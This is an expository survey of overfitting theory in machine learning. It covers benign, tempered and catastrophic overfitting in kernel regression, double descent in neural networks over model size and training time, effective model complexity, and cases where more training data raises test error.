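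They used an approximate formula for the test error. For each direction $i$, a number $L_i$ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the signal there that the model learns:

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \sum_i L_i = n, \qquad \text{test error} \to M\sigma^2, \quad M = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}.$$

The middle equation determines $\kappa$ and sets the model's total learning at exactly $n$ units, one for each example. As $n$ grows, the unlearned signal becomes negligible and the model multiplies the noise by $M$.

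If the eigenvalues fall steeply, the model learns about $n$ directions almost completely and the others hardly at all. Then $\sum L_i^2$ is close to $n$ and $M$ is very large, much like in ordinary regression with as many parameters as examples, where error peaks. If the eigenvalues fall very slowly, most of the budget is spread in tiny amounts over a very large number of directions, so $\sum L_i^2$ is far below $n$ and $M$ is close to 1.

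For a power law, $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives $\sum L_i^2 = (1 - 1/\alpha)\,n$, so $M = \alpha$. The test error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$ and the excess error to $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$, which is tempered overfitting. This is Mallinar and colleagues' central result. They also used the same formula to prove that error goes to infinity if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $i^{-\ln i}$, and that any fixed ridge penalty makes the fit benign, though the fit is then no longer exact.

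The table applies the formula to three spectra.

| Eigenvalues | $M$ with 1,000 examples | $M$ with a million examples | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1 and $n^2$ of $1/n^2$ | 1.011 | 1.00001 | Benign |
| $1/i^2$ | 2 | 2 | Tempered |
| $1/2^i$ | about 690 | about 690,000 | Catastrophic |

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels differ in a similar way. For inputs a distance $r$ apart and a chosen width $w$, the Gaussian kernel gives a similarity of $e^{-r^2/w^2}$ and the Laplace kernel gives $e^{-r/w}$. The Gaussian is smooth at $r=0$, whereas the Laplace has a sharp corner there, and smoother kernels have eigenvalues that fall faster. For data that fill $d$ dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's $i$-th eigenvalue falls roughly as $e^{-i^{2/d}}$, faster than any power law, so its overfitting is catastrophic. The Laplace kernel's falls as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$, so its overfitting is tempered. The same holds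 for the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks. In experiments on pure noise, Mallinar and colleagues saw the Laplace kernel's error level off and the Gaussian's grow as they added examples.

The spectrum alone does not always determine the type of overfitting. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) analyses data with one direction of unusually high variance. In one case, overfitting can be catastrophic if the true weights have a component along that direction, but is tempered if they have none.

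### Why low-dimensional problems look more classical

The Laplace kernel's exponent is $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so the formula gives an excess error of $\sigma^2/d$. Fitting the noise exactly adds an error equal to 100% of the noise variance with one input dimension, 10% with ten and 1% with a hundred. The usual illustration of overfitting is a one-dimensional plot, so it shows a case where the added error is close to its largest.

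Straight-line interpolation gives a geometric reason. In one dimension, each prediction is a weighted average of the two nearest noisy labels. In two dimensions, the training points form the corners of triangles, and each prediction averages three labels. In $d$ dimensions it averages $d+1$. Averaging over all positions inside one of these shapes gives an excess error of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{d+2},$$

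which is 67% of the noise variance in one dimension, 17% in ten and 2% in a hundred. More dimensions give each new input more neighbours to average over, so a single wrong label matters less.

This calculation also checks the kernel formula. In one dimension with plenty of data, the Laplace kernel produces almost the same curve as straight-line interpolation, so its true excess error is $\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma^2$, while the formula gives $\sigma^2$. It identifies the right type of overfitting but gets the constant wrong because it treats the kernel's features as random and normally distributed. Mallinar and colleagues said this assumption needs checking for each kernel.

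Dimension also explains the apparent conflict between the two papers. Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting over a wide range of conditions when the number of features grows faster than $n$. Mallinar and colleagues held the input dimension fixed while $n$ grew, and found that common methods are tempered or worse. Where the settings coincide, both groups found that the same narrow class of slowly falling infinite spectra is benign, and Mallinar and colleagues showed that the power laws Bartlett and colleagues had ruled out as benign are tempered.

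The passing spectrum shows how both descriptions can apply to one data source. With 1,000 examples, it has 10 strong directions and a million weak ones. If we keep those directions fixed and collect more data, $M$ is about $1/(1 - 10/n - n/1{,}000{,}000)$. $M$ is 1.01 at 1,000 examples, 1.1 at 100,000 and 2 at 500,000. Overfitting looks benign as long as there are far fewer examples than weak directions, but it would not be benign in the limit. Mallinar and colleagues consider a fixed dimension the more realistic limit, since photographs do not gain pixels as more of them are collected. But a real dataset is finite, and the theory with growing dimension may describe it better if it has far fewer examples than directions.

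Adding parameters does not remove the effect of low dimension. The Laplace kernel already has infinitely many features, and its overfitting is still tempered. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader result, which covers every exact fit whose roughness, measured by the size of its derivatives, is within a constant factor of the minimum. For a range of such roughness measures, the excess error of these fits stays above a positive constant in any fixed dimension, however much data there is.

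The proof relies on noisy training points that are well separated from their neighbours. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label cannot return to the true value immediately, so it is also wrong in a small region around the point. With more data, these regions become smaller but more numerous, and their total share of the space stays constant. Benign overfitting in a fixed dimension therefore requires spikes at the noisy points that narrow faster than the gaps between examples. The weighted average with infinite weights achieves this, and Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Haas and co-workers (2023) showing that kernel regression with a suitable width can too.

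Similar results exist for small neural networks. Karhadkar and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Kornowski and co-workers of two-layer networks, trained on data where the right answer is always the same but noise flips some labels. Overfitting was tempered in one dimension and benign when the dimension was at least of order $n^2\log n$, which is in the millions for $n = 1{,}000$ examples. They also describe a one-dimensional result by Joshi and co-workers, in which the same kind of fit is tempered when measured by absolute error and catastrophic when measured by squared error.

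### Experiments on neural networks

To find out which type of overfitting ordinary networks show, Mallinar and colleagues flipped a proportion of the training labels, trained to an exact fit and measured the error on correctly labelled test images, using larger and larger training sets. If the overfitting were benign, the error would fall towards zero with more data at every moderate noise level. In one experiment, where a large image classifier learned to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, flipping more labels led to more test errors. This effect persisted as the training set grew, which indicates tempered overfitting.

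The same result held with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and with a three-layer network trained on artificial inputs that all had the same correct label. Even in the second case, slight noise kept the network from learning to always predict that label. With large training sets, the test error in classification roughly equaled the share of flipped labels, so 20% wrong labels led to about 20% wrong predictions. No theory explained why they matched.

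On images of the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN, the error of networks whose training was stopped early approached zero as the data grew, even with many flipped labels, while the error of interpolating networks levelled off. In a training run on artificial data with five input dimensions, the network's error quickly came close to the best possible, then rose steadily as the network began to fit the noise, and settled at a level that hardly depended on the number of examples.

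More recent experiments complicate this contrast. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars from CIFAR-10. The cars had random labels, and the test used only new cats and dogs. Small and shallow networks got worse as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper ones reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car's random label, and it hardly rose with further training.

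A network can easily memorise random labels on cars without harming its predictions, since no test image resembles a car. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. With at least ten parameters per training image, the deeper networks still predicted best after memorising all the random labels, although the error of some then visibly rose. So early-stopped networks are not always better than interpolating ones. However, this doesn't show that the interpolating networks overfit benignly, because their training sets had at most 9,216 images, and the lowest error in a training run can still level off above the best possible error as the data grow. The networks also classified the training images as labelled, but their outputs didn't match the labels exactly, so their squared training error stayed above zero.

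Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced the effect mathematically in kernel regression, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow in proportion. The linear part of their kernel learns the true rule, and the nonlinear remainder fits the random labels. The remainder also acts as a ridge penalty, as it does in Mei and Montanari's random-feature model. When 20% of the labels are random, training to an exact fit gives the lowest error at any point in training if the linear part's coefficient is at most about 0.69 times the remainder's. Above that ratio, stopping earlier is better. They left open how deep networks might come to have a similar balance between the two parts.

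Other theories of networks reach narrower conclusions. In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025), whether overfitting is benign or harmful depends on the number of examples multiplied by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs, not the labels. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier theories of this kind predict harmful overfitting once the noise specific to each input passes a threshold, yet such failures are rare in practice. It attributes the mismatch to an unrealistic model of the data. When the noise differs between classes, as it does in real images, memorising rare examples can improve predictions.

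### Predicting the type from data

In kernel regression, researchers can predict the type of overfitting by estimating the kernel's spectrum. Simon and colleagues did this for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a convolutional kernel. They estimated the power-law exponent $\alpha$ from how $1/\operatorname{Tr}(K_n^{-1})$, where $K_n$ is the kernel matrix, shrank as they added examples. Fitting a line directly to the measured eigenvalues is simpler, but it gave wrong answers on artificial data whose exponent they knew. The spectra of all three datasets were close to power laws, which makes overfitting tempered under Mallinar and colleagues' theorem. Simon and colleagues still found that exact fits were best on these datasets. This is compatible with the theorem because the original labels contain so little noise that multiplying it by $\alpha$ adds almost no error.

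In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predicted how test error would fall as the number of examples grew, without computing the kernel matrix. They approximated each of the kernel's eigenvalues as a product of the raw data's variances along its main directions, times a constant that depends on the kernel. They then combined these eigenvalues with a polynomial approximation of the true labels to predict the error. The predictions were accurate for several kernels on SVHN, ImageNet and an enlarged version of CIFAR-10.

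The method requires a kernel that is wide compared with the data, and data that are close enough to normally distributed. For the Laplace kernel and the kernel of wide ReLU networks, the data must also vary in many directions, as measured by $R_0$ of the raw data. The predictions became less accurate from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to ordinary tables of data, so the theory worked better on the more complex datasets. Karkada and colleagues predicted error at particular sample sizes and did not classify the overfitting, but the eigenvalues they estimated determine its type in Mallinar and colleagues' theorem.

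No comparable prediction exists for networks that learn their own features, because their spectrum changes during training. Bartlett and colleagues noted that their theorem does not strictly apply even to very wide networks that behave like linear models, because those networks' features are not combinations of independent variables. Mallinar and colleagues' evidence on networks comes only from experiments, on datasets of moderate size at most. They left open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on some other tasks, and how much input dimension contributes to the effect in networks.

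Nikolaou offers a practical substitute that works for any type of model. The method trains the model separately on two halves of the data and compares the two sets of predictions on new inputs, which need no labels. If the predictions agree even though the halves contain different wrong labels, the noise has little effect on them. Nikolaou used this to choose among overparameterised models on 15 real datasets with noisy labels. The gap in performance between the chosen models and the best candidate was 60% smaller than when models were chosen by testing on held-out data. The comparison is misleading when models are too simple to learn the pattern, because they can agree on the same wrong answer, and when noise affects some classes more than others.

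## When do neural networks show double descent?

Neural networks show double descent most clearly when some training labels are wrong and training continues until the networks fit nearly all the labels. With clean labels, test error sometimes peaks as networks grow, but it may only level off for a while near the interpolation threshold. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that Nakkiran and colleagues ran in 2019, and later studies support some of their conclusions better than others.

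### Networks of increasing size

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 and a simpler five-layer convolutional network to classify images, using many widths of each. With 64 filters in its first layer, the five-layer network has about 1.6 million parameters and can classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They also trained transformers to translate German to English and English to French, and varied the length of the vectors that represent words.

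The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Most of the five-layer networks trained for 500,000 steps, or about 1,300 epochs, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The transformers trained for 80,000 steps. To add label noise, the researchers gave each training image a random wrong label with a fixed probability and kept that label throughout training.

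The table shows where they found a peak in test error. A dash means that they reported no result.

| Data | Network | Label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, Adam | None | Yes | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, SGD | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
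| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer, SGD | None | Yes | No |
| Translation | Transformer | None added | Yes | No |

On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the threshold and then fell again. Label noise turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even with clean labels, and noise made it more prominent. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work, described the peak without added noise as "smaller and easy to miss". The five-layer networks had a peak on clean CIFAR-10 when trained with the Adam optimiser but not with SGD.

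Nakkiran and colleagues thought that double descent could occur without randomness in the labels. They imagined changing some of the labels by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect predictor could still get every label right, but the network would have to memorise the changed labels just as it memorises random ones, so they expected the same curve. In their view, label noise makes a dataset harder for the model. This agrees with linear regression, where a missing feature can produce a peak even if every label is exact. Their view could also explain the peak on CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class. However, they did not test the complicated rule in an experiment.

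"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) argues that the peak in test error occurs at the interpolation threshold. Its best evidence is that the two moved together. Label noise and data augmentation (randomly cropping and mirroring the images) make the training data harder to fit, and each moved both the threshold and the peak to wider networks. Adding training examples had the same effect.

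Nakkiran and colleagues gave much the same explanation as Belkin and colleagues, that a network at the threshold can fit the training data exactly in only one way. They supported this with ensembles of five networks, each trained with different random label errors. Taking the networks' majority vote helped most near the threshold, where the individual networks were most sensitive to noise.

Cheng and Spiegel repeated the five-layer experiment in 2026, with 20% label noise, 200,000 steps and a different method of normalising the signals inside the network. They found the peak again. In related runs, averaging the predictions of 32 or more separately trained networks removed it. They did not train on clean labels, so their work confirms the original result only for noisy labels.

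In an experiment with completely random labels, whether a peak appeared depended on the measure of error. The share of wrong answers had no peak, because no classifier can do better than 90% wrong on ten random classes. Cross-entropy loss did peak, because the networks at the threshold were extremely confident in their wrong answers. It reached an average of 8.66, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800 instead of 1 in 10.

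### Effective model complexity

Counting parameters does not locate the threshold in a neural network. In Cheng and Spiegel's runs with random labels, the peak was at a width of 14 filters, or about 76,000 parameters. By Belkin and colleagues' count, matching ten outputs for each of 50,000 images would take 500,000 parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the threshold by what training achieves. Let $T$ be a complete training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps. Let $S$ be a set of $n$ examples drawn from a data source $\mathcal{D}$, and let $T(S)$ be the trained model. The *effective model complexity* is

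$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal{D},\epsilon}(T) = \max\big\{\,n \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\big[\text{training error of } T(S)\big] \le \epsilon \,\big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number. In words, it is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit, on average, with a training error of at most $\epsilon$. In random-feature regression it equals the number of features, which gives the familiar threshold. In a neural network, longer training usually raises it, and label noise lowers it.

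Their hypothesis compares this number with the number of training examples actually used, $n$:

- **EMC well below $n$.** Any change that raises the EMC lowers test error.
- **EMC well above $n$.** Here too, any change that raises the EMC lowers test error.
- **EMC close to $n$.** A change that raises the EMC may lower test error or raise it.

Suppose a network can fit 10,000 images and has 50,000 to learn from. According to the hypothesis, widening it until it can fit 20,000 should help. Increasing the number it can fit from 45,000 to 55,000 may hurt, and increasing it from 200,000 to 400,000 should help again. The hypothesis allows added complexity to do harm only in an interval around the 50,000-image threshold, whereas the classical trade-off predicts harm at every size beyond the best one.

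Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured the EMC directly. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it classified every example correctly, they started again with fresh weights and a larger sample. They continued until the network failed, and repeated each failed run with three other random starts in case the initial weights had caused the failure. They also checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping too soon.

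The EMC depended on almost every factor tested. Among image datasets, it was highest for MNIST and lowest for ImageNet. On a set of artificial images, convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled examples than they had parameters, while fully connected networks could not. Both could fit far fewer examples with random labels. SGD fitted more examples than gradient descent that used the whole dataset at each step, but not when the labels were random. The more a network's EMC on correct labels exceeded its EMC on random ones, the smaller the gap between its training and test error tended to be, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

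When the threshold is low, an experiment may show only the second descent. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST images. Test error fell steadily as the networks widened, at every training set size. They explained that ten or fewer units were enough to fit every training set exactly, so nearly all their networks were past the threshold. A network with ten units has about 8,000 parameters, far fewer than the 60,000 images in the largest set.

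They called their result a partial reproduction of double descent, but the curve has no peak, so it could equally be called monotone improvement. The result cannot show whether a peak would appear with labels that are harder to fit.

### Double descent over training time

If longer training raises the EMC, a single network can cross the threshold while it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on ResNet18s of different sizes, using CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In small networks, which never came close to fitting the training data, test error fell steadily. In medium-sized networks, which only just fitted the data by the end, test error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop training early. In large networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again.

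The large networks' test error fell, rose and fell again with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, and under three ways of changing the step size during training. In some runs with 10% label noise, the error was lower at the end of training than at the first minimum. A rise in test error is therefore not always a good reason to stop training, but someone watching a single run cannot tell from the rise alone whether the network is medium-sized or large.

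Double descent over training time depends more heavily on label noise than double descent over model size. None of the clean-label settings in the 2019 experiments showed it, even on CIFAR-100, where a peak over model size did appear. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also reports that the peak over training time disappeared when the label noise was removed.

 

A simple classifier retrained on that network's internal features did better than the network's own output, so part of the error came from the final layer.

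A possible exception comes from particle physics. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), large networks sorted simulated collisions into four types. Test loss peaked partway through training on 7 million events split unequally among the types, but not on 800,000 events split equally. The paper suggests that an unequal split makes the network learn some features much later than others, but the two datasets also differ in size, so the comparison does not establish this.

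Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, tracked three fully connected networks as they trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. The networks had about 3.7, 9.2 and 14.4 million weights, calculated from their layer widths. Only the largest showed double descent in its test loss. For the first 100 epochs, it learned the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again.

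Kubo and colleagues considered this consistent with the small, medium and large networks of 2019, but the results match only loosely. Their smallest network overfitted and did not recover, although a small network should improve steadily. The middle network's loss levelled off instead of following the U-shaped curve that would be expected. Both trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest, so too little training probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The networks differed in both depth and width, which makes it hard to tell what caused their different results.

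They then looked inside the networks for a cause. As training went on, correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different signals, especially in the later layers. They proposed that one part of the network learns the general pattern while another memorises the wrong labels, which would explain how a network can fit noise without repeating it on new images. However, the signals separated about as much in the middle network, which had no second descent, so separation alone is not enough to produce one. In the largest network, a single unit in the second layer also became far more active than the others around when test loss began to fall. Similar units appeared late in the other two networks, but without a fall in test loss.

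Kubo and colleagues called the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, but they used only one size of dataset, so they could not show that the overfitting was benign in Mallinar and colleagues' sense.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, provide a better test of the link between size and training time. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), small models improved throughout training, while larger ones showed double descent. Among models of different widths trained for the same number of steps, a peak appeared only if training was long enough, and it moved towards narrower models as training continued. The hypothesis predicts this, because longer training lets narrower models reach the threshold. It does not explain why the first fall and the rise happened at nearly the same time in all the larger models. Width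 affected only the second descent, which was steeper in wider models.

### Weaknesses of the hypothesis

The hypothesis correctly predicts which way the peak moves when noise, augmentation or training time changes, but it is much less precise about where the peak begins and ends.

One difficulty is choosing $\epsilon$. Nakkiran and colleagues used 0.1 as a rule of thumb and said they had no principled way to choose it. With 10% label noise, a network that learned every true class and memorised no wrong labels would have a training error of 10%, so this rule would count it as fitting its data however many examples there were. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that requiring 98% training accuracy instead of 100% made little difference to their results. This suggests that the exact threshold may matter little when $\epsilon$ is small, but it does not justify 0.1.

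The width of the critical interval is a more serious problem. Nakkiran and colleagues said that it depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they did not fully understand. Without a way to calculate it, almost any harmful increase in complexity can count as falling inside the interval. For example, Kubo and colleagues' smallest network fitted its training data about as well as the largest one but never had a second descent. This contradicts the hypothesis if the network's EMC was well above 50,000, but not if it was only slightly above.

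Measuring the EMC could settle such cases, but it requires more data than the network was trained on. Showing that a procedure can fit 200,000 images requires running it on that many, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues generated 20 million artificial images to get around this. Each measurement also takes a series of complete training runs. They considered this feasible for the networks they studied, but it would take a very large amount of compute for a model that needs a lot to train even once.

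The hypothesis describes a pattern but doesn't explain its cause. OpenAI said that SGD leads large networks to good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand", and left the mechanism as an open question.

### When the loss has no reachable minimum

The hypothesis concerns networks that predict labels, and its threshold depends on how many of those labels they predict correctly. Other tasks have no labels to match exactly. Survival models, for example, estimate the risk over time of an event such as death, often from studies that many patients leave before the event happens. The true risk is never observed, so it is unclear what would count as an exact fit.

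In *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, Liu, Cai and Li (2025) defined interpolation for survival models as reaching the lowest possible training loss. They proved that four kinds of neural survival model can each get as close to that minimum as desired with a finite number of parameters, but that none can reach it while its weights stay within fixed limits.

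DeepSurv, a neural network that predicts patient survival, can always lower its training loss a little more by exaggerating the differences in risk between patients. It gives each patient a risk score, and its loss compares the score of each patient who dies with the scores of those still in the study. If only one other patient remains and the patient who dies has a score higher by $g$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$. The loss is about 0.007 for a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 for a gap of 10, but no finite gap makes it zero.

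In simulations with 3,500 patients and no explicit regularisation, the four models behaved differently as they grew:

| Model | How it treats time | Test loss past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | Continuous | Clear second descent, ending above the first minimum |
| DeepSurv | Continuous | Slight second descent, ending well above the first minimum |
| Nnet-Survival | In intervals | Rises sharply |
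| N-MTLR | In intervals | Rises |

A small network was best in every case. Liu and colleagues concluded that the loss function determines whether a second descent appears. Their theorems apply equally to all four models, so they cannot explain the differences on their own. Their explanation is that PC-Hazard's loss flattens out evenly as its weights grow, so training settles down, while in the other models different parts of the loss pull the weights in conflicting directions. They inferred this from the form of each loss and the simulated curves, but did not prove it.

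Double descent can still occur when weights can grow without bound. Cross-entropy loss also has no minimum at finite weights once a network classifies every training example correctly, yet Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers with it and found clear second descents. They plotted classification error, which depends only on which class gets the highest probability, whereas Liu and colleagues plotted test loss, which also penalises overconfidence. In their DeepSurv simulation, the true risks would have given a training loss of about 6.6, but larger networks pushed the loss towards zero and predicted risks much more extreme than the true ones. A second descent in classification error is therefore weak evidence that a large network's probabilities or risk estimates will also improve.

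## How does the amount of data move a model from one regime to the other?

Adding training examples moves the interpolation threshold to larger models, so a model of fixed size can go from overparameterised to underparameterised as its dataset grows. A linear regression with 100 parameters is overparameterised with 50 examples, predicts worst with about 100, and is underparameterised with 1,000. Whether a model has too many parameters therefore depends on the size of its training set. More data can make an overparameterised model's predictions worse as the dataset grows towards the threshold.

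### One model, more examples

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, fixed the number of parameters in the equal-features regression and varied the number of examples. In terms of $n$, Hastie and colleagues' formula for the excess error becomes

$$\text{excess error} \approx \begin{cases} r^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n} & n < p,\\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p} & n > p. \end{cases}$$

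The table applies it to 100 parameters, with noise variance 1 and signal strength 5.

| Examples $n$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 110 almost triples the error. The extra examples reduce the bias from 2.5 to zero because the data now cover all 100 directions of feature space. But the data barely cover some of these directions, and the resulting small singular values raise the variance from 1 to 10. With 50 examples, the variance was lower because the minimum-norm solution ignored half the directions. Without regularisation, someone with 110 examples would get better predictions by discarding 60 of them, although a well-chosen ridge penalty is a better remedy.

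Nakkiran also calculated the effect of adding a single example $x$ below the threshold. The variance due to label noise rises by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\|(X^\top)^+x\|^2}{\|x_\perp\|^2},$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions the earlier examples do not cover. The squared length of $x_\perp$ averages $p-n$, so it shrinks as the threshold approaches and the increase in variance grows. By the large-sample formula, the 51st example lowers the bias by 0.05 and raises the variance by 0.04, a tiny net gain. The 91st also lowers the bias by 0.05, but it raises the variance by 1.1. Above the threshold more data helps again, and the 111th example cuts the variance by 0.9.

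In this example, error falls until there are 55 training examples, then rises to a peak, and does not return to its earlier low until there are about 129. Between 80 and 120 examples, the model does worse than always predicting zero. Below the threshold, error stops falling and starts to rise at $n = p(1-1/\sqrt{S})$, where $S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. With 1,000 parameters and a ratio of 100, as in Nakkiran's simulation, the first 900 examples reduce error. If the ratio is 1 or less, error rises from the first example up to the threshold.

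These figures describe large datasets or averages over many datasets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error varies from one finite dataset to another. Under certain assumptions, it compares confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes and confirms that more data hurts.

### A lower curve and a shifted peak

More training data lowers most of the curve of test error against model size, but it also shifts the curve's peak toward larger models. A model that was past the peak can therefore end up at the peak when data is added.

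The misspecified regression model shows both effects. Take the earlier case in which a model with the first $p$ features misses a share $(1+p/100)^{-2}$ of the signal, with the same signal strength and noise as above. The features stay the same as the dataset grows, and Hastie and colleagues' formula gives these excess errors:

| Parameters $p$ | 100 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
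| 20 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 180 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| 280 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 900 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Doubling the data from 100 to 200 examples helps the smallest and largest models but hurts those with about 150 to 330 parameters. With 100 examples, the best model has about 280 parameters and is past the threshold. With 200, the best model has about 70 parameters and is below the threshold. With 1,000, the best model again has about 280 parameters, but that is now well below the threshold.

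Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers that translated German to English. They compared training sets of 4,000 and 18,000 samples, with no added label noise. Test loss was generally lower with the larger set, but it peaked at a larger model size. As a result, at some intermediate model sizes, the transformer trained on 4.5 times as much data had a higher test loss. They also varied the amount of data for two transformers of fixed size, and both had a range in which more samples raised the test loss.

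In their five-layer convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with label noise, the two effects roughly cancelled at some widths. Doubling the data brought no improvement over one range of widths, and quadrupling it brought none over another. More data helped networks well below or well above the threshold. The extra images did not change the effective model complexity, which is the number of images each training procedure could fit, but they raised the number it had to fit.

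All these networks were trained to completion. When Nakkiran and colleagues instead stopped training at the best moment, they saw no case in which more data hurt, though they knew of no reason it could not happen.

### How often more data hurts

A learning curve plots error against the number of examples, and "peaking" is an older statistical term for a peak in that curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that peaking, unlike many other irregularities in these curves, can occur even when the model can express the right answer. It attributes the peak to instability in the fitted model, which agrees with the regression example.

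In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common such curves are in ordinary use. They trained more than 20 standard classification methods on 72 spreadsheet-style datasets, with 25 repeats at each of many training set sizes. Error rose significantly somewhere in 11.1% of the curves, and 4.4% had a peak followed by a recovery. Their test allows up to 5% false positives in the worst case, so the 4.4% figure is weak evidence on its own.

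The error of linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of least-squares regression, peaked when the number of examples was roughly equal to the number of features. Decision trees and ensembles of trees had the most regular curves. In 7.1% of all curves, error at the largest training size was still significantly higher than at some smaller size. Error might fall again with more data in some of these cases, but double descent does not explain a lasting rise. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout and left open whether tuning the methods would remove the irregularities.

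### Noise, dimension and variety

The threshold can differ between two datasets with the same number of examples. One reason is label noise, though its effect depends on the training objective. With squared loss, a linear model's threshold is at one example per parameter whether or not the labels are correct, so noise raises the peak in test error without moving it.

Hinge loss only requires each example to be on the correct side of a boundary by a set margin. A linear classifier can meet this requirement for any number of examples if a linear rule produced all the labels. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates how the threshold changes when a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random. It falls from infinity with no random labels to Deng and colleagues' figure of two examples per parameter when all labels are random.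 For small $\varepsilon$, the threshold is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$, so cutting the share of random labels by a factor of eight only doubles the number of examples the classifier can fit. In this setting, adding examples moves the threshold to larger models, and cleaning the labels moves it to smaller ones.

Test error can have a second peak where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions, as in the random-feature models of *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*. This peak comes only from label noise, and the ridge-like effect of the features' nonlinear part keeps it low unless the labels are very noisy. The paper's three-layer neural networks also show two peaks. With CIFAR-10 images, whose variance differs greatly between directions, several peaks appear before the number of examples reaches the number of input dimensions. More data can therefore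 hurt long before there are as many examples as parameters.

Variety in the data matters because repeated examples add little. In linear regression, an exact copy of an example and its label adds no new direction to the input data. If we copy each of 50 examples 20 times, the minimum-norm solution and its error don't change.

Near-copies are harder to count. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) treats a dataset as draws from $K$ equally common underlying meanings, each of which can appear in different words. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the changes that two differently worded examples with the same meaning make to the model's parameters. Under the paper's assumptions, averaging over $n$ examples reduces random variation as much as averaging over

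$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho/K}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 meanings and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 examples count as about 1,700, and no amount of rewording can take the total above 2,000. The paper finds that this limit shrinks with scale. The formula describes how well training averages out random variation, though, and does not locate the interpolation threshold.

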